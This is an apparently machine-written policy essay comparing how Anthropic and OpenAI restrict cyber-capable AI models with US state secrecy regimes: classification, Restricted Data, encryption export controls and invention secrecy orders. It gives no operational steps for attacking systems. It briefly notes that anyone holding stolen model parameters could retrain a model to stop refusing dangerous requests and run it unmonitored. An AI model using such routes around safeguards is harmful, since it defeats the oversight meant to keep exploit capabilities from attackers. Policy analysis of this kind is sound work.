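# Company control of dangerous AI capabilities compared with state secrecy

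## What companies and governments restrict

Some skills and knowledge can be used for both defence and attack, so whoever controls them has to decide who else may have them. Governments have long done this by classifying documents, treating nuclear weapons data as secret from the outset, and licensing encryption exports. In 2026 two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, began doing it on a large scale for their own products. Their newest models can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and the companies allow full use of this ability only to people and organisations they have approved. Since June 2026 the US government has had a growing say in who gets approved.

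A security engineer who suspects a dangerous flaw in the open-source program she maintains might ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to confirm that an attacker could use it. If a misuse filter (software that detects and blocks dangerous requests to a model) stops the request, she can apply as an individual to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. She shows a passport or driver's licence, describes her work and accepts the terms, and she may also need to take a live photograph of herself with her phone. Anthropic aims to answer within two days, and if it rejects her, she may reapply after seven days. If it accepts her, the filter lets more of her work through. Anthropic keeps records of what she does and may narrow or withdraw her access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

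Another engineer, employed by a defence contractor, wants to read a classified report on weaknesses in a military network. He first needs a security clearance, a government finding that a person may be trusted with classified information. According to the *FAQs* of the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, individuals cannot apply on their own and contractors cannot clear their own staff. RAND's *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* explains that he must be a US citizen, hold a job that requires the access and have a government agency as sponsor. Once cleared, he must still sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that his particular job requires this particular secret, under *Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. Alternatively, under section 3.5 of the order, he can ask the agency to review the report for declassification,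 which would lift the secrecy altogether, if he can describe the report well enough for the agency to find it.

The first engineer's request is difficult for the company because she wants a dual-use capability, one that serves both protection and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code" and may intend either to repair the code or to break into a system that runs it. More specialised skills can also serve both purposes. A model that can take apart a finished program without its source code helps an analyst recognise malware, but it also helps an attacker look for a way into someone else's product.

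The strength of the skill also matters. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quoted Anthropic's comparison of two of its models on flaws that Firefox's developers had already repaired. The older model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned the flaws into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview did so 181 times. A browser's developers can use a working exploit to show that a bug needs urgent repair, but an attacker can use the same exploit alone or as part of a longer attack.

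Once a cleared engineer has read a secret report, the agency that holds it cannot track what he does with the contents or make him forget them. A company that gives someone access to a restricted AI model can still monitor and limit how they use it, because the model stays on computers that the company runs or rents. Filters may inspect each request sent to those computers, and the user receives the model's answer unless a filter blocks it. The company can also record the exchange, refuse some requests, and close the account to end the user's access.

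That supervision has gaps. Some customers have agreements under which the company retains none of their data. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company may know less about the user, setting and purpose of a request that comes through another firm's platform, and that it may limit access to its more permissive models in such cases.

### The four regimes

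Ordinary classification is a government's formal marking of information as secret, with rules on who may see it and for how long. In the United States it rests largely on presidential orders, the first of which Franklin Roosevelt issued in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. *Executive Order 13526* sets four conditions. An official with classifying authority must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must fall into one of eight subject areas, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. Finally, the official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. Information is Confidential if the expected damage is neither serious nor exceptionally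 grave, Secret if it is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. Clearances, the need-to-know rule and penalties for leaking then restrict access and deter disclosure. The second condition excludes a lot of privately held information. For example, if an engineer with no government ties finds a flaw in a power-station controller, the order gives no official the power to classify her notes.

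Through the Atomic Energy Act, Congress created a separate category of information called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Because the definition starts from "all data", lawyers have taken it to mean that such information is "born secret", or secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it and even if no official has marked it. The government can prosecute people who disclose it. It can also seek a prior restraint, which bans publication in advance, but it has tested that power in court only once, in 1979, and the case left the law largely unsettled.

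The US government controlled exports of cryptography, the practice of scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it, without trying to keep it secret from its own citizens. An American could buy strong encryption software in a shop and study the mathematics in a library, but the seller needed government permission, called an export licence, to send the software abroad. The State Department ran the system while encryption was on the same list as tanks and missiles, and the Commerce Department took over commercial products in 1996. Export law also applies inside the country. An engineer in Ohio who releases controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office has made a "deemed export" and may need a licence. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private notice called an "is-informed letter".

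In a restricted-access programme, the newest of the four, a company gives only approved users access to a model, or to a less restricted version of it. The company relies on contract terms, identity checks, misuse filters and its ability to cut users off. The programmes vary widely in size. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* began with a short list of large firms and just over 40 other organisations, while OpenAI planned in April 2026 to admit thousands of individual defenders to Trusted Access for Cyber. No statute created either programme, and at first the companies alone picked the members.

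Companies no longer choose alone who gets access to their frontier models. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets up a voluntary process in which officials and developers together choose the trusted partners who get early access to covered frontier models. A model is covered if its cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the government sets through classified tests. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies and other organisations get the latest models. A White House official, speaking to CNBC, denied that the White House approves private companies' releases. Outsiders cannot easily check either account against the rules, because the White House did not release the testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework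 for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Information, parameters and access

"Locking down" an AI system can mean restricting information, the model's parameters, or access to the running model. Classification and Restricted Data apply to information, while company programmes apply to access. Export law has covered encryption software and the know-how behind it, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to control access to AI models.

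Information is a fact, a design or a text, such as the dimensions of a bomb component or the location of a bug. Anyone who learns it can easily repeat it. A government may keep treating it as secret after a leak, and *Executive Order 13526* rules out automatic declassification in that case, but the order cannot make people forget what they have already read.

A model's parameters are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that it acquires in training and that determine how it responds. They are stored in very large files. Anyone with these files and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's knowledge and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. If a developer publishes the parameters, the model becomes open-weight, and anyone can run it even if the developer later wants to withdraw it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their strongest models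 secret, and their access programmes depend on that secrecy.

A company that offers a model as a service can vary access by user, by skill and by version. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small number of trusted organisations Mythos 5, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes as a version of Fable without the strict safeguards on biology and cyber work. OpenAI made a similar division for its Astra model in September. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that a broad release was coming but only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power.

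Access can also end quickly. Days after unveiling Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic took them offline to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Neither Anthropic nor the government could have taken an open-weight model offline in this way.

The things that companies and governments restrict overlap in practice. Someone with access to a model can ask it to find a software flaw, and closing their account afterwards does not take back what they learned. How useful that information is to an attacker then depends on whether the flaw has been fixed. Anthropic's researchers found a bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and reported it to the maintainers, who fixed it. Willison traced the fix and confirmed that the surrounding code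 was 27 years old. Knowing about that bug does not help an attacker on a machine with the fix installed. A thief who copied the model's parameters would be in a much stronger position, because he could keep looking for new bugs with nobody watching.

### Legitimacy, accountability and due process

Disputes over these restrictions depend on three terms that people often use loosely. One is legitimacy, which is the right to make a decision that others have reason to accept, as distinct from the power to make it. A landlord with a spare key has the power to lock a tenant out, but without a court eviction order he has no right to do so, and the tenant has no reason to accept it. Similarly, a company that holds the only copy of a model's parameters has the power to decide who can use the model, but this doesn't settle whether it has the right to decide.

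Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. A football club's treasurer is accountable if she must present the books to the members every year and they can vote her out. If she only sends them a newsletter about the finances, she is informing them but is not accountable to them. The AI companies have promised some outside scrutiny. The voluntary accord of 29 September includes independent audits, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the companies' leaders and the chairs of the administration's AI task force agreed on 3 December to an end-of-month deadline for hiring the auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor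 model safety’*, lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. By the definition above, the audits will make those companies accountable only if somebody can act on what the auditors find.

Due process is fair procedure before or after a decision against someone: notice, reasons, a hearing and an impartial decider. A school that wants to suspend a pupil for cheating gives her due process if it tells her about the accusation, explains the grounds, listens to her side and leaves the decision to someone other than the teacher who accused her. Due process doesn't depend on whether she cheated, since a school can reach the correct result unfairly.

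### Chronology

The dates below run from the first American statute on nuclear secrecy to the first week of December 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 1946 | President Truman signs the first Atomic Energy Act, which creates Restricted Data |
| 30 August 1954 | President Eisenhower signs the Act that replaces it |
| March 1979 | A federal judge temporarily bars *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb |
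| November 1996 | President Clinton moves commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce Department control |
| January 2000 | The Commerce Department relaxes export rules for most commercial encryption products |
| 29 December 2009 | President Obama signs Executive Order 13526 on classification |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing |
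| 14 April 2026 | OpenAI offers vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic announces a US government order restricting access to its new models |
| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration approves; Anthropic gets permission to restore Mythos 5 to a small group |
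| July 2026 | CNBC reports that the administration is dictating access to the newest models |
| August 2026 | The White House finalises its testing framework without publishing it |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI says it will limit access to Astra's strongest cyber capabilities |
| 29 September 2026 | President Trump and AI company chiefs sign a voluntary safety accord |
| October 2026 | Anthropic divides its Cyber Verification Program into three levels of access |
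| 3 December 2026 | Task force chairs and company leaders set the accord's first deadlines |

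## Deciding that something is too dangerous to release

An American official who wants to keep a fact secret must follow a procedure set by the President and sign the result. AI companies follow their own written policies when they hold back a model, and may go beyond them, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

The government's classification procedure is still the one set out in 2009 in *Executive Order 13526*. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises classification across the government. Its director signed new rules for appeals in August 2026, and ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* cites the order as the source of the rules on all three levels of secrecy.

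### How an official classifies

Suppose an engineer at a defence contractor discovers that a cheap transmitter can jam a navy radio. She cannot classify the discovery herself. Under section 1.3 of the order, she must protect it as if it were already classified and promptly send it to the agency responsible for the subject, which has 30 days to decide. The decision belongs to an "original classification authority", who can be the President, the Vice President, an agency head or another official the President has designated, or someone to whom they have given the power in writing. These officials must take training every year, which covers how to avoid classifying too much, and they lose the power if they miss it without a waiver.

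The official first checks that the information is the government's to classify, and then looks for it on the order's list of eight subjects:

- military plans, weapons systems and operations
- information from foreign governments
- intelligence activities, sources and methods, and cryptology
- foreign relations
- scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security
- government programmes for safeguarding nuclear materials or facilities
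- vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations and infrastructure relating to national security
- weapons of mass destruction

The jamming flaw easily fits, as would much else that the government handles, so the decision depends mostly on the test of damage. If jamming would disrupt routine messages, the official might expect plain "damage" and choose Confidential. A flaw that could cut off a warship in combat might do "serious" damage, which means Secret, and one that could silence the command of nuclear submarines might do "exceptionally grave" damage, which means Top Secret. These are only illustrations. The order gives no examples, so two careful officials could reasonably disagree.

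Two rules favour openness. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one with significant doubt about which level to apply must choose the lower one. But the first rule creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

The order also bans some reasons for secrecy. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. They also may not classify basic research that has no clear link to national security. If the navy had ignored warnings about its radio for ten years, it could not classify the file to hide that. But it could classify the flaw for a proper reason, and the warnings might be in the same file. The ban depends on officials' motives, which outsiders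 can seldom see.

Finally, the official marks the document with its classification level, his name and position (or a personal identifier), his agency, a brief reason for classifying it, and the date or event that will end the secrecy. He must be able to describe the damage he expects, but the written reason need only cite the relevant subject on the list. The Obama administration published the order on a White House page, *21st Century Government*, and presented it there partly as a remedy for over-classification.

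### One decision, many documents

Few people hold this original authority. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counted 1,661 of them in 19 agencies. Of these, 694 could classify information up to Top Secret, 963 up to Secret and four only as Confidential. ISOO judged that many holders across the government did not need the authority. At one agency, four people held it and none had used it in nearly 15 years.

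However, most people with a security clearance can classify derivatively. An analyst who quotes or summarises classified material copies its markings into her own document, and the order obliges her to respect the original decision. If she draws on several sources, she applies the longest period of secrecy among them. Agencies also issue classification guides, which list types of information with the level and duration for each. Once an official has entered the jamming frequency in a guide as Secret, the part of any email or budget request that mentions it is Secret too, even if the official was wrong to classify it.

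In fiscal year 2016, agencies made 39,240 original classification decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases its Annual Report to the President* (2017). That is about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one, although many of the derivative decisions will have drawn on originals from earlier years. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the number of original decisions was the lowest since record-keeping began in 1980, and that it had exceeded 230,000 a year a decade earlier.

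These totals are too uncertain to rely on heavily. FAS warned that they combine dozens of agency estimates based on inconsistent and sometimes unreliable sampling. In 2024 ISOO inspected an agency that had reported creating hundreds of classified documents and found that most were email replies or forwards. Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) pointed out that the official report for fiscal 2018 left out the number of original decisions. ISOO's director at the time cited the difficulty of collecting and analysing the agencies' data.

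### How much over-classification there is

People inside the US classification system have long said that it produces too many secrets. James Clapper told senators "We do overclassify" in 2010, at his nomination hearing for Director of National Intelligence. In May 2026, the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President and Congress on secrecy, still described the problem as chronic in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025*.

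Measuring overclassification is harder, partly because the term can mean classifying information that should never have been secret, classifying it at too high a level, or keeping it secret for too long. FAS's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* argued that there was no generally accepted definition, and that the Pentagon's inspector general had therefore looked mainly at how officials classified information and much less at whether they should have classified it.

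Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, have reached different conclusions. *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), from the inspectors' own council, CIGIE, brought together reviews of 13 agencies. Five of the 13 inspectors found over-classification in 2013, and three still found it in 2016. These counts of agencies do not measure the share of documents that were wrongly secret. Aftergood (2015), in *IC Inspector General Finds No Overclassification*, was surprised that the inspector general for the intelligence agencies found no cases. That inspector reported finding nothing classified for reasons the order bans. A search for those motives would miss officials who over-classify out of honest caution.

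Inspections of documents mostly catch clerical mistakes. ISOO examined 161 classified documents in fiscal 2024 and found errors in 34% of them, most often a missing list of sources. That error rate doesn't measure how many of the government's secrets are needless. The guides were in a worse state, with only one of the nine that ISOO reviewed that year meeting every requirement.

Public requests for declassification provide stronger evidence. In fiscal 2016, agencies reviewed 248,413 pages in response to such requests, releasing 47% in full and 37% in part and keeping 15% entirely secret. Unredacted reported that the interagency panel that hears appeals fully upheld the agency's decision only 7% of the time in fiscal 2017. But requesters choose which documents to ask for, and a document may have been properly classified at first. These figures are therefore better evidence that documents stay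 secret too long than that officials were wrong to classify them. Over-classification certainly exists, but its extent is unknown.

### Company thresholds

AI companies write down levels of skill at which a model needs more protection. The three frameworks below differ in both wording and coverage.

| Framework | Cyber threshold | Chemical and biological threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
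| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.1, April 2026) | None among those that Anthropic assessed for Mythos Preview | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons and use them. CB-2: significant help for, say, an expert-backed team to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | The Responsible Scaling Officer, after internal feedback |
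| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High: removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: lets experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without human help | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
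| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | A corporate governance body |

A fact becomes secret once an official finds that it meets the test for Secret, but a model that crosses a company's threshold may still go on sale. OpenAI's framework requires the company to have adequate safeguards before release if a model is rated High, and during development as well if it is rated Critical. Anthropic used to tie each threshold to a fixed set of protections. Since February 2026, its staff have put more weight on an overall judgement of risk, though they must still address whether a model has crossed a threshold.

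The company's nearest equivalent to a classification guide is the misuse filter. Staff decide which kinds of request are too dangerous, and the software applies their decision to every user. A mistake in either a filter or a guide is repeated wherever it is applied, but the company can correct a filter in one place, while a wrongly marked fact may appear in thousands of documents.

Whether a model crosses a threshold depends heavily on how the company interprets words such as "significantly". In its system card for Mythos Preview (the report on testing that accompanies a new model), Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading" the model already gave significant help to the people whom CB-2 describes, because it made them generally more productive, as did many other models. The company read the threshold as something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, concluded that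 Mythos Preview fell short, and said that it would probably revise the policy to match. That reading is sensible, since a threshold that every good research assistant crosses would be useless. But Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, and it was interpreting its own rule and planning to change the text afterwards. An agency official can also interpret "serious damage" loosely, but only the President can rewrite the order.

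### The decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began to worry about Mythos Preview while they were still training it. Early signs of its ability led them to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour review before using a model widely inside the company. They wanted some assurance that it would not damage Anthropic's own systems. The model passed, and employees began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

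Further testing showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists. Anthropic reasoned that this ability, though very useful to defenders, would speed up attacks if everyone had it, so it decided to give the model to a few partners for defensive work.

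Anthropic also assessed the model under its Responsible Scaling Policy. To test it against the CB-2 threshold, the company had experts compare its scientific abilities with those of sources and specialists of varying quality. In a separate trial, biology PhD graduates constructed the same scenarios that the experts had used on the model, and Anthropic assessed whether the scenarios were feasible. It also compared the model's work on biological sequences with that of top performers in the American labour market. Anthropic concluded that the model fell below CB-2 because of weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. The company found it hard to be confident either way about CB-1, and applied strong misuse filters regardless.

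Its overall finding was that catastrophic risks remained low. In a footnote, Anthropic added that its decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The most prominent restriction an AI company had yet placed on a model was therefore not required by Anthropic's own policy for dangerous models.

This is defensible because a policy written in advance will miss some dangers. A company that noticed a new danger and released the model anyway because no rule forbade it would deserve criticism. But without a written test, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether Mythos Preview had met it, whether a rival's model would meet it, or what would have to change before Anthropic lifted the restriction. An official who classifies a document must at least choose from a public list of subjects and set a date or event that ends the secrecy.

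Anthropic published far more of its evidence than a classifying agency would. The system card is 244 pages long, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic also published a technical post on the cyber findings alongside the card. But in the card's account of the release decision, the company wrote "we decided" and named no individual. A classified document, by contrast, identifies the official responsible, but the evidence stays secret.

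Outsiders could check some of the claims. Once a maintainer had repaired a flaw, anyone could inspect the repair, as Willison did with the one in OpenBSD. Claims about unrepaired flaws were harder to check, because publishing the proof would have helped attackers. Nobody could repeat the comparison of Firefox exploits without access to the model. Anthropic chose to give access to outside testers, including government organisations, and to take their results on cyber and other risks into account, but it still decided what those results meant.

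The decision to withhold the model also depended on guesses about how many criminals would use it and how fast defenders would fix the flaws it found, which no test of the model could measure. Anthropic acknowledged that the model had become too capable for many of the company's most objective tests, and that it increasingly relied on subjective evidence, such as staff reports, to judge the model's abilities.

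### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Astra model reached the top level of the company's written cyber threshold. OpenAI gave the first warning on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, staff had concluded that they could not rule out Critical capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI announced limits on Astra's strongest cyber functions and said that a programme named Daybreak Blue would give more defenders access to those functions after the first testers.

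Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly and confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. The company said it had greatly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity. OpenAI (2026) also published a system card and logged later changes to it, including updates to some of the alignment tests on 22 September.

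Within five months, one company held back a model that its policy would have let it release, and another sold a model that met the highest cyber threshold in its framework. OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cyber functions from most customers, so the two decisions were more alike than they seem. Still, they show that readers can learn little from a rating alone about who will be able to use a model. Readers also need to know which safeguards the company added and how well they work.

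### Which way each side errs

Officials have a personal incentive to classify when in doubt, although the order's rules on doubt favour openness. They may be held responsible for what follows if they fail to mark a dangerous fact, but they are unlikely to face consequences for marking a harmless one Secret. The order provides for sanctions against people who classify improperly, but none of the 13 inspectors general reported that an agency had imposed any. Nor did any of them find an agency that had rewarded accurate classification, which the law allows, or suspended an employee's power to classify over missed training.

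Defenders of caution can reply that the two mistakes are unequal, since the government can release a needless secret later but cannot recall a fact once it is out. That is a good argument for a short delay, but a weaker one when secrecy lasts for years or when the people denied the information need it. With a software flaw, those people may include the only engineers able to repair it. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that over-classification "interferes with accurate, actionable, and timely information sharing".

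Companies may be tempted either to exaggerate a model's danger or to play it down. Calling a model dangerous can make it sound impressive, and critics have suspected AI companies of doing this since February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2. The model could write passable paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Some people consider the delay a publicity stunt, while others consider it a sensible rehearsal. Critics had the same suspicion about Mythos Preview, but the evidence of danger was much better because outsiders could examine the flaws it had found once maintainers had repaired them, whereas the concern about GPT-2 rested on what people might do with fluent text. Withholding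 a model also costs its maker sales, though a company that expects to sell access later may recover some of that money.

A company earns revenue sooner if it calls a model safe, and outsiders have less evidence for checking that judgment. Anthropic admitted in the Mythos Preview card that it had found oversights late in its testing that put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. It deserves credit for publishing this, and for applying filters when it could not tell whether the model had crossed CB-1. OpenAI gave Astra the rating that brings the heaviest duties under its own framework. But the companies made these choices themselves, and a company under more commercial pressure could choose differently without breaking any rule. Companies would have less room to adjust a test in their favor if they had to settle it before seeing the results. In April Anthropic applied no written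 cyber threshold to Mythos Preview, and it proposed rewording its biological threshold after seeing how the model performed.

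## The right to restrict what private people have made

A government that classifies a report by its own analysts is keeping its own papers private, much as a firm does with its accounts. It needs a stronger justification to silence an inventor or a magazine that never worked for it. It also needs that stronger justification to restrict the AI models that officials now worry about, because private companies built them.

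### Where ordinary classification stops

*Executive Order 13526* covers only information that the US government owns, controls, produced or commissioned. Claude Mythos Preview meets none of these conditions, since Anthropic's staff trained it, Anthropic holds the parameters and no agency ordered the work. An agency can't bring the model under the order by announcing that it controls it, because the order defines control as a power of the agency that originated the information. President Jimmy Carter's 1978 order was more explicit, barring officials from classifying the product of non-government research unless the work revealed secrets that an agency had shown the researcher, or unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in the work.

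Officials can still classify much of the information surrounding a private model. If an intelligence agency uses Mythos Preview to find a flaw in a foreign radar system, the agency has produced that finding and can mark it Secret. The government also keeps secret the tests that decide whether a model is a covered frontier model, so a cleared company engineer who has seen them cannot describe them in a system card. If the Pentagon paid a company to train a version for military use, officials could treat the result as information produced for the government, but they would still have no power to classify the model the company built for its ordinary customers.

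The US government would need an Act of Congress to restrict AI research done by private people. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) found no existing authority for an agency to classify AI research. They expect judges to apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. Congress has given officials the power to restrict private knowledge in two fields, atomic energy and patent applications.

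### Born secret

Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the atomic energy bill, in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, Congress found it difficult to distinguish the two. News of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada came early in 1946, and Congress decided to control nearly everything. The table compares the definition of Restricted Data in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* with the later one, as it appears in *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982).

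| Subject | 1946 | 1954, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" | "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons" |
| Materials | "the production of fissionable material" | "the production of special nuclear material" |
| Energy | "the use of fissionable material in the production of power" | "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy" |
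| Exceptions | Data that the Atomic Energy Commission judges safe to publish | Data that the government has declassified or removed from the category |

"All data" covers ideas and measurements as well as documents. Quist points out that because information enters the category automatically, the government can only remove it.

If a retired physicist working at home from library books finds a better shape for a bomb's core, her notes are Restricted Data under the Act as soon as she writes them, even if she has never heard of the category. An AI model's answer describing the same design would also seem to fit the definition, which makes no exception for machine-produced data.

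Whether she commits a crime by sharing the notes depends on what she intends or has reason to believe. Under the 1946 Act, a person who disclosed Restricted Data intending to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. A person who merely had reason to believe that someone would use the data to injure the country, or to help a foreign one, faced up to ten years in prison. Only the Attorney General could order a prosecution. Congress abolished the death penalty for these offences in 1969, but a life sentence is still possible.

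Section 230 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* lets the government act before a crime is committed. If officials believe that someone is about to break the Act, the Attorney General can ask a federal court for an injunction forbidding it, and anyone who defies the injunction is in contempt of court.

In the 1946 Act, Congress also barred new patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones in return for "just compensation". Anyone who made an invention useful for those purposes had 60 days to report it to the Atomic Energy Commission, unless a patent application already described it.

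Laser enrichment of uranium is a very rare public example of the government restricting privately produced information. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that most reactors and uranium bombs need, and enrichment raises that share. The Australian company Silex Systems developed a way to do this with finely tuned lasers. The nuclear industry was interested because the method might be cheaper than centrifuges, but arms-control specialists worried that a small laser plant might be easy to hide. In June 2001 the US Department of Energy announced that certain privately produced information about the process was Restricted Data.

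The project continued under secrecy. The US and Australian governments already had an agreement covering the technology, and in 2012 American regulators licensed a commercial plant in North Carolina, though nobody built it. Silex's partners needed government permission to enrich uranium in any case, so they had little to gain from defying the department. An AI company does not need a similar licence to train a model.

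### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives officials a narrower power. An inventor who wants a patent must describe the invention to the Patent Office, which would normally publish the description. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* requires the Commissioner of Patents to let the defence agencies inspect an application if he thinks publication might harm national security. If an agency concludes that it would, the Commissioner must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Wilful disclosure can bring a fine and up to two years in prison, and the inventor can also lose any claim against the government over the invention.

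An order lasts at most a year, but the Commissioner must renew it whenever the agency finds that the national interest still requires secrecy. During a war or a declared national emergency, it continues without annual renewal. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Patent Office.

The inventor can also claim compensation for damage caused by the order and for any government use of the invention. If the two sides cannot settle, the agency may pay up to 75% of the sum it considers just, and the inventor can sue for the rest or for more. The loss is hard to prove because the inventor is not allowed to show the invention to buyers. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles and came under secrecy orders. They sued in 2014 after years of appeals. The government lifted the orders and paid them $63,000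 before any judge had ruled on whether the orders were constitutional.

At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, almost three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. None of the new orders went to private inventors, meaning people who are neither government employees nor contractors. In the five years from 2020, private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders, about one in nine. The government mostly uses the Invention Secrecy Act on work it paid for. The Federation calls the orders on private inventors constitutionally suspect because they restrain a citizen's speech in advance.

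An AI company can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent, since patent law does not require it to describe its model's parameters to anyone. An order under the Act could cover a patent application for, say, a new method of training models to find software flaws, but only after the inventor had submitted it to the government.

### *United States v. The Progressive*

The US government has gone to court only once to stop a magazine from printing Restricted Data. The article's author, Howard Morland, was a freelance journalist and former Air Force pilot with some college physics and no security clearance. He believed that secrecy about the hydrogen bomb did more to stifle public debate than to stop foreign governments from building one, and he set out to prove it by working out the secret himself.

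He read encyclopaedia articles, textbooks and public government reports, toured weapons plants as a visiting journalist, and questioned scientists and officials. From these he worked out the central idea, that radiation from an exploding fission bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, prepared to print his article under the title "The H-Bomb Secret". A draft reached the Department of Energy, whose officials offered to rewrite the passages they considered secret. The editors refused, and in March 1979 the government sued.

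Government lawyers argued that the article contained Restricted Data, and that the magazine had reason to believe publication would help foreign countries. Under this theory, it did not matter that Morland had never handled a secret document. They also argued that harmless public facts could become secret when combined, if the combination threatened immediate and irreparable harm. The magazine's lawyers replied that Morland had used only open sources, that the statute was too vague to restrict the press, and that the First Amendment forbade the ban. Cabinet secretaries and the physicist Hans Bethe supported the government with sworn statements, while several scientists from Argonne National Laboratory supported the magazine.

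Judge Robert Warren accepted that courts should presume a prior restraint to be unconstitutional. But he distinguished Morland's article from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing in 1971. He reasoned that the Pentagon Papers dealt with past events and that no statute had authorised an injunction against them. Morland's article described a weapon that other countries might still want to build, and the Atomic Energy Act provided for injunctions. Warren compared the technical details to troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had long given as an example of information that a government could stop a newspaper from printing. He saw no reason why the public needed those details to debate nuclear policy.

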